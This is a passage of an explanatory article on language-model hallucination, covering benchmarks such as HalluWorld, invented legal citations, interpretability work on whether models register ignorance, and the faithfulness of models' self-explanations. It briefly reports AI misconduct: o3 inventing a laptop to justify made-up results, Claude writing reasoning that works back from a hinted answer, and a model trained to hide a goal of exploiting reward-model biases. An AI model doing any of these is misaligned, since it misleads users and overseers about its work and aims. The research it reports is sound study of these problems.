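When a model gets a recall question wrong, the tester usually can't tell whether it lacked the fact or mishandled it. *HalluWorld*, published by Liu and colleagues in May 2026, avoids this problem by asking about worlds whose complete state a program tracks. It defines a hallucination as any claim that is false in this "reference world". The researchers control how much of the world to show the model and which source it should trust when two conflict.

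The test has three parts:

- The gridworld part has 839 questions on 33 levels of a simple game, with rooms, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. The model reads a description of the level and says, for example, how many objects are in view or what will happen after a certain move.
- The chess part has 350 questions. The researchers start from positions in real chess puzzles and play 14 random legal moves, which takes the game away from anything familiar. For some questions they remove the board, so the model has to work out the position from the moves.
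- The terminal part has 529 questions about 110 software tasks. The model reads up to 60,000 characters of command-line output from another AI agent's work, and has to say, for instance, whether a command succeeded.

These are the error rates for some of the models in the gridworld. The two GPT-4o models date from 2024.

| Model | Reading what is in view | Remembering earlier observations | Predicting what will happen |
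|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% |

The best of these models make very few mistakes when reading directly observed facts. Models have become much better at memory questions, though GPT-5.5 still got about one in 17 wrong. They have improved much less at prediction, which GPT-5.5's overall error rate of 5% doesn't reflect because the test contains many more of the easier questions. Liu and colleagues found the same general pattern across the three parts.

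More reasoning didn't reliably help. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.6 misread the scene less often (1.7%) but more often wrongly predicted what would happen (25.2%).

Some of the prediction errors have another cause. The harder levels contain notice boards that contradict what the model has observed, and the models tended to rely on the boards, although the test's rules required them to use their own observations. A model that could simulate the fire or flood correctly may therefore still give a wrong answer on those levels.

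Knowing when to abstain didn't carry over well from one setting to another. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.1% of the questions that tested whether it recognised the limits of its evidence. In the terminal part, where 107 questions tested for overconfident answers, models struggled to judge when they should decline. The terminal logs are long and messy, so missing information is harder to notice. The researchers also kept only the harder terminal questions, so their error rates would overstate how often a coding agent goes wrong in ordinary use.

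*HalluWorld* defines hallucination broadly. It includes reasoning mistakes, such as miscalculating where a fire will spread, that few people would describe as making something up. Many of the questions also require a yes or no, a number or a location, which leaves the model little room to express doubt. The results are more useful for identifying which kinds of error persist than for estimating how often a chatbot invents facts.

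### What has changed since 2023

Artificial Analysis launched its recall test in November 2025, so it can't track progress from 2023, but the change over even one year is large. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, GPT-5.1 had 81% and Grok 4 had 64%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro got 56 questions in 100 right, so its hallucination rate implies about 39 wrong answers. On the same version of the test in September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon got 7 or 8 wrong, with only six fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro.

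Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI reduced guessing without losing accuracy. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

The best models also answer more questions correctly than before. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right and about 37% wrong. Fable 5.2 got 79% right and 12% wrong on the revised test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

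Claude models have also become less likely to invent actions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. When a prompt called for an unavailable tool, such as a database, earlier Claude models often made up results as though they had used it. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in 26.0% of these tests, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Mythos Preview also passed 93.8% of tests in which the prompt referred to a missing attachment or contained a blank the user had forgotten to fill in.

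Models still often guess, however. When the most accurate models from Anthropic and OpenAI don't produce the right answer, they state a wrong one more than half the time. The Gemini 4 models show that a leading developer can greatly reduce this figure if it accepts many more unanswered questions, which the usual accuracy tests discourage. The *HalluWorld* results suggest that newer models have improved much less at predicting the consequences of events than at reading and remembering.

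### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have been submitting AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases with such citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

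The number of cases depends on how reliable the models are, but also on how many lawyers use AI, which models they choose, whether they check the citations, and how carefully judges and opposing lawyers look for fakes. So this eightfold rise doesn't mean that models became eight times less reliable. Calculating a hallucination rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers wrote with the help of AI.

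Even a low error rate can cause frequent trouble in legal work, because a single filing may cite dozens of cases. If a model invented one citation in 100, and the errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. Some tests of legal work now account for this. Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

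## Does a model register that it does not know the answer?

A model could avoid inventing court cases by declining to answer whenever it had no real case to cite. This would require its internal state to differ depending on whether it had the answer. Researchers have looked for this difference in models' outputs and, more recently, in their activations.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models of up to 52 billion weights answer questions and then judge their own answers. They showed each model the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with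 a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

Models were worse at rejecting every option in a multiple-choice question. When "none of the above" replaced one of the choices, even the largest model picked it too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone, before the model had proposed any answer. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

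A common score for such predictions is AUROC, the chance that a random case the model gets right receives a higher confidence than a random case it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. On new trivia questions, P(IK) scored 0.864. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Training on those tasks as well raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853.

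A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) seems to reflect something about the particular model, though general difficulty may still explain much of its accuracy.

### Comparing several answers to the same question

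A model with no information about somebody's birthday will tend to give a different date each time. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed to catch arbitrary errors, measures this variation. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
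3. Compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i.

Suppose that five of ten answers give a person's birthplace as Leeds, three as York and two as Hull. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The standard version of the method instead weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but this simpler version performs about equally well.

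Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 at predicting which answers were wrong, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a simple classifier using the model's activations. Some of semantic entropy's mistakes came from how it grouped answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct answer as likely wrong.

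The main weakness of semantic entropy is that ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on others, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). The first score is below chance (0.5) because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy by definition, so a correct answer can at best tie with them.

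Agreement among a model's answers can be misleading in capable models too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a finding by Ding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The paper's own experiments indicate that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent, which would make checking for agreement less useful for current models.

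Farquhar and colleagues concluded that language models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. But the variation in answers that they measured doesn't require an internal state that represents ignorance, just as a die needs no such state to give different numbers on different rolls. Finding such a state requires looking at the model's activations.

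### Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that are each active on only a few texts and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features raise or lower the activity of others, then tested these hypotheses by changing the features' activity in the original model.

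Haiku was tested with the name of an unknown person, Michael Batkin. Given an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, outside the chat format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When the Assistant was asked the same thing, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features pushes the model towards an apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

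The researchers made Haiku hallucinate a sport for Batkin by turning up the "known answer" features while it processed the question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the answer was quite consistently chess. When the researchers turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

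A half-familiar name can cause the same failure even when researchers don't interfere with the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, and it declined. They then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active and held back the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

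In this case, recognising the author's name was enough to stop the model from refusing, although the question was about a title. This might explain some invented references that the theory about facts seen only once does not, but it is a single example.

The account of the circuit is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. The examples they present are cases where their method succeeded, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

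### Changing what a model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in smaller models whose weights are public. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many mostly inactive components, to look for components that distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types.

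One component was active on known names and another on unknown ones. The unknown-name component responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while the known-name component responded to the correct versions. The unknown-name component was also more often active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The clearest signals were in the middle layers.

To test whether the components affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-name component made the model decline nearly every question. Removing the network's ability to write to that component greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the known-name component reduced them only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to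 discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment also indicates how the signal works. When a model recalls a fact, attention in the later layers carries information from the entity's name to the place where the answer will begin. Turning up the unknown-name component reduced this attention, even for famous names.

Ferrando and colleagues found these components with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet changing the components altered refusals in the chat model. So the model seems to learn to recognise names in pretraining and to connect this ability to declining in post-training. This fits Haiku's behaviour, since it invented a sport for Batkin when completing a sentence but declined when speaking as the Assistant.

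The signal had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure that it knew an entity, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening either component changed its answers only slightly.

They also found a component in an earlier Gemma chat model that was related to wrong answers. It was active before the model began to answer, and it separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that information was missing, such as one that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

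### Signals that the answer does not use

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the same small Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two groups using the model's activations. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

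The researchers then tried to use the signal to stop the model from making things up. They subtracted the average activations for real things from those for invented ones, and added the resulting pattern of activity, called a direction, while the model was answering. This made the model fabricate more. Adding a different direction, built from the output weights for words such as "Unfortunately", reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% without making the model refuse any questions about real things.

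Both directions were nearly at right angles to the one that produces refusals. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06 for the direction taken from activations and 0.12 for the one built from output weights. When Galeone and colleagues rotated the output-weight direction by 15 degrees towards refusal, the model declined 60% of a harder set of questions about plausible but invented things, such as the Treaty of Valmora, up from 13%. It wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things.

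Every invented name in the first set was obviously invented, so a classifier could have separated them perfectly by how odd they look. In reply, Galeone and colleagues point out that one part of the network could also tell obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. But that result could reflect how often a name appears in text.

The angles don't explain the fabrication either. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine, 0.20, but declined every question about an invented thing. Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine can't predict whether a direction will control a behaviour.

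Galeone and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who made the same model decline to answer almost everything by turning up one component. Timing may explain the difference. Ferrando and colleagues intervened on components that are clearest in the middle layers, before later attention has finished collecting facts about the name. Galeone and colleagues mostly intervened in the last few layers, and amplifying a component in layer 22 of 26 by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

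Timing also matters in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using questions that nobody can answer and questions whose supporting passage lacks the necessary information. Just before the first word of a reply, they compared the most probable token that would start an answer with the most probable token that would start a refusal. Their margin is

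Δ = ln(P(answering token) / P(declining token)).

When Δ is positive, the model gives the answering token a higher probability than the declining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of +3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of Δ matched whether the models then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models carried information about the difference. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

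Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote declining come later and often fail to outweigh them. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions when the output of the declining components was multiplied by 1,000.

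Removing the answering components also made models answer more often and made them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The two groups therefore don't simply counteract each other, and the answering components must carry much of the information a model needs to decline.

To measure how much information the models didn't use, the researchers trained a small classifier on the activity of these components. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins. It also cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two new question sets, accuracy improved by only 6.9 points, so part of the original gain may have come from learning what unanswerable questions looked like in the first three sets.

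Semantic entropy performed close to chance in this experiment, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60. A model can give the same unfounded answer every time, or consistently say that nobody knows, and the entropy will be low in both cases.

The circuit in these ten models differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition suppresses it. The studies used different models, methods and questions, so both accounts may be right. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the questions that a model should have declined had no available answer. Recognising such a question is different from a model recognising that it doesn't know an answer that exists, and the results don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

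Whether a model declines may also depend on how easily it can produce a plausible answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 200 questions about each of 15 relations, using invented people, companies, stars and other subjects. For some relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country, a single linear formula approximately maps the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. The formula works less well for others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive.

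The models invented answers more often for relations where the formula worked better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. For example, one model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The formula may let the model produce a country even for a building it knows nothing about. But Lu and colleagues didn't test this by changing the activations, and some relations may have answers that are easier to guess.

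### Errors that look like knowledge

If someone asks where Barack Obama was born and a model replies "Chicago", it is wrong, but Obama's connection with Chicago is real. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination. They contrast it with answers that have little to do with the subject, such as a city picked for an unknown woman named Brenda Johnston. (The paper's own example of a correct statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is an error of the first kind, since he taught there but studied elsewhere.)

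Cheang and colleagues sorted errors into these types by blocking the attention that carries information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 completions by LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations.

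They then trained detectors to tell each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
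| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The subject's popularity alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the model's activations did, but it was no better than chance on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly whether the answer is true.

Training a model to decline questions had the same difficulty. After being trained on 1,000 unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After being trained on 1,000 associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

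Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated if they relied heavily on the subject's name, so attention to the name was bound to resemble that in correct answers. But other activations, which the sorting hadn't used, were also similar. The experiments covered two fairly small models and short factual completions, so larger models that reason before answering might do better.

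Associated errors were most common for popular subjects. In the most popular group, LLaMA answered correctly 52% of the time, made associated errors 14% of the time and made unassociated errors 34% of the time. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated error, since he is known for work on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field.

### Familiar words and known facts

The experiments on Gemma and Haiku suggest that a model's activations can differ before it answers, depending on whether it knows the answer. The model may still invent an answer when it does not know, so a fluent invention is poor evidence that its activations are the same in both cases.

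That leaves much of the strong imitation claim intact, because a name's familiarity is only information about words and which words appear together. Even a spell-checker can flag "Joordan" as unfamiliar. Better evidence of knowledge would be a signal that distinguishes a true statement about Obama from a false but natural-sounding one. The best detector's score of 0.69 on associated errors suggests that LLaMA has at most a weak signal of this sort. Truth probes, which are classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, test for it more directly.

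The familiarity signal also isn't a belief about the model's own ignorance unless it guides what the model says and does. In Haiku it often seems to do so, because an unfamiliar name leaves the default refusal in place. The connection is much weaker in the small Gemma model. Its activations separate Norlandia from real countries, but it often names a capital for Norlandia anyway.

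## Do a model's explanations of its own answers report what it did?

When asked how it reached an answer, a model usually gives a plausible explanation, but it produces that explanation in the same way as any other text. The explanation may therefore describe how the model reached the answer, or only how a person might have reached it. The small Gemma model gives some reason to doubt what models say about themselves, since it tended to claim to know films and players even when it got every fact about them wrong.

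### False reasons that people give sincerely

People often can't explain their own choices correctly either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied it had affected their choice.

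Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the process behind them. In another of their experiments, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect, so having read it gave readers no better insight into what had affected them.

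Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* recounts that people missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It also fits the definition of confabulation that *Stranger than Fiction* takes from Coltheart and Turner, which is answering a question without access to the answer, when one could have said "I don't know", and without meaning to deceive. Unlike the medical definition, this one doesn't require the speaker to believe the answer.

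The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to think something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process. Researchers can sometimes avoid this objection with a language model by comparing its explanation with the steps inside the network.

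### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison for a simple sum. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and puts the sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which give a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

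When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it computed the answer in this conversation and found the same parallel paths as before.

Imitation explains the mismatch well. Schools teach addition by carrying the one, so the training text contains many descriptions of that method, but presumably none of the method Haiku uses. Haiku learned how people explain addition by predicting those descriptions. It also had to develop a way to get sums right without writing out the steps, and nothing in training required its explanation to match that method. Like the students who hadn't read the passage about the crib, Haiku can give the usual explanation without observing the process.

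But imitation of human explanations doesn't account for how Haiku adds. The last-digit features are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they help Haiku predict the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku had learned a procedure it could use in unfamiliar settings, though it described a different one when asked.

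This is a single example from a small model released in 2024. The explanation was also partly right, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want a way to check the answer, which carrying the one provides.

### A laptop that did not exist

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, gave a false account of how it got its results. Futurism reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research company, found that o3 produced justifications for made-up results when users questioned them. It wrote that it did calculations on an external MacBook Pro and copied the results into ChatGPT, although it had no laptop.

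Programmers who post results online often mention the computer they used, so o3 may have been repeating what a person would say. Post-training may also have contributed, if it rewarded replies that users found convincing. Transluce's observation doesn't distinguish between these causes, but in either case the explanation didn't come from a record of what the model had done.

### Explaining a choice that was never made

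*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models explained choices they had made later than they claimed. The researchers showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model's internal state was the same whether it would later reveal option 3 or option 8. When the researchers asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options.

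A model's explanation matched whichever option it had named. Participants in the experiment with swapped faces had made a choice before they explained the wrong one, whereas the model made its choice only by stating it.

When the researchers put a particular choice into the conversation and labelled it secret, the models later assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. If the text also included a reason for the choice, the models reported that reason accurately. They gave explanations just as readily when the text contained no reason to report.

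### Working out which reason drove a choice

In most conversations, a model has information that affects its choice, but it is hard to find out which part mattered. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) inferred this from the model's other choices. They asked four small models, each with and without reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

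For each model, setting and theme, the researchers collected 4,800 choices and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, and β₀ allows for a general preference for A or B. The ratings count as −1, 0 and 1, and d_f is A's rating on attribute f minus B's. The weight β_f measures how strongly that attribute affects the model's choices. The table gives an invented example in which β₀ is zero.

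| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference (d) | Weight (β) | Contribution (β × d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | low | medium | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adherence | medium | medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Durability | high | low | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, which gives drug A a probability of 0.82. Efficacy contributes most to the predicted choice, so it counts as the driver. If the model chose drug A but gave durability as its reason, its explanation would not match the driver.

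On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight was about 11% less accurate, so the models had priorities that carried over from one problem to the next. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute the models named matched the one inferred to have driven their choice.

That figure probably makes the models' explanations look worse than they were. When the regression predicted the wrong option, the attribute it identified as the driver normally favoured the option the model had rejected, so a sensible explanation of the model's choice couldn't match it. Mismatches also arose when two attributes were nearly tied as the driver. When Freedman and Toni inferred the driver from the option the model actually chose, the model's explanation disagreed with it in 42.0% of the closest quarter of cases but only 11.0% of the clearest quarter.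 However, often only one or two attributes favoured the chosen option, so a model could match the driver fairly often just by naming any plausible attribute.

The researchers also tested 314 cases, from three combinations of model and theme, in which the driver inferred by the regression differed from the attribute the model had named. Removing the inferred driver from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. So the regression, which used only the model's past choices, was better than the model at identifying what its choice depended on.

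Making the choice gave the models little advantage in explaining it. In a fresh conversation, Freedman and Toni asked the same model to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models' explanations of their own choices did. Similarly, people who hadn't read the passage from *Rabbit, Run* predicted what its readers would report.

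The explanations weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases. Freedman and Toni call the priorities behind the choices "superficial beliefs", because these priorities make a model's behaviour predictable even though the model reports them imperfectly. The models were small and the problems artificial, so explanations could match priorities more or less closely in ordinary use.

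### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards. The model reads its own earlier words as it continues, so a written calculation can help produce the answer. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, switching on reasoning made a model's stated reason match the factor inferred to have driven its choice more often for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B in all three themes. For GPT-5-nano choosing between policies, the match rose from 55.4% to 75.0%. The match fell for Ministral-3-14B, but there the researchers had to compare two separately trained versions of the model. These figures cover only the models' final stated reasons, and don't show whether each step of the reasoning contributed to the choice.

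In 2025, Anthropic compared the steps Claude wrote with its activations. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude described taking the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found features for that step. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. If the prompt contained a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it.

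A written argument can therefore look the same whether it produced the answer or was built to fit one. The failure to find a cosine calculation is less conclusive than the other two findings, because the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed it. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort, so the researchers couldn't check the thousands of words that reasoning models may write.

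A model can explain itself inaccurately even when it has the relevant information. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to it in the model's activations.

### Detecting a concept that researchers insert

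There is some evidence that models can report on their activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected anything, adding the pattern while the model processed the question.

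A response counted as a success only if the model identified the inserted concept and reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word. Without the requirement to report the thought first, the model could have inferred the insertion from its own repeated writing about dust. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. With nothing inserted, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely.

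Lindsey tested whether inserting a pattern simply makes the model more likely to say yes. The same patterns did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Random patterns were also harder to detect than concepts. Even at a much greater strength, the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Most attempts still failed. In one, Lindsey inserted the concept of the ocean, and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger insertions could make the model lose track of the question. Base models often reported an inserted thought when there was none, and did so at least as often as they correctly identified a real one. Even in successful trials, Opus added details that nothing in the experiment supports, such as that the thought felt like a light coming on in a dark room.

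Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped faces. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. A model that judged only from the text would have responded the same way both times, so Opus must have used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say "bread".

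Haiku would have needed much more than these abilities to explain how it added the numbers. Detecting a concept is much simpler than identifying the steps that led to an answer, and Lindsey thinks the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. But the experiments are evidence against the view that everything a model says about itself imitates human self-descriptions, because changing the activations changed the report in the right direction.

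The prompt can strongly affect whether such information reaches the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. The model normally denied that anything had happened, and detected only 0.3% of the insertions. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had inserted.

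A document like this could encourage a model to play an introspective character, but that alone wouldn't help it pick the right concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a network into the words the network would be most likely to output if processing stopped there. The logit lens showed clear signs of detection even when the model's answer was that it had noticed nothing, and these signs weakened in the last layers. Qwen's answer didn't use information in its activations, as when the small Gemma model named a capital for Norlandia.

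## Do language models represent the world or only the text?

Most of the signals described so far concern the text or the model's own processing, such as whether a name is familiar or which digits a sum contains. A belief about Australia would also need activations that concern Australia. If the argument from form is right, a system trained only on text can't develop such activations. Bender made that argument with a story about an octopus, a year before the paper on stochastic parrots.

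### The octopus on the cable

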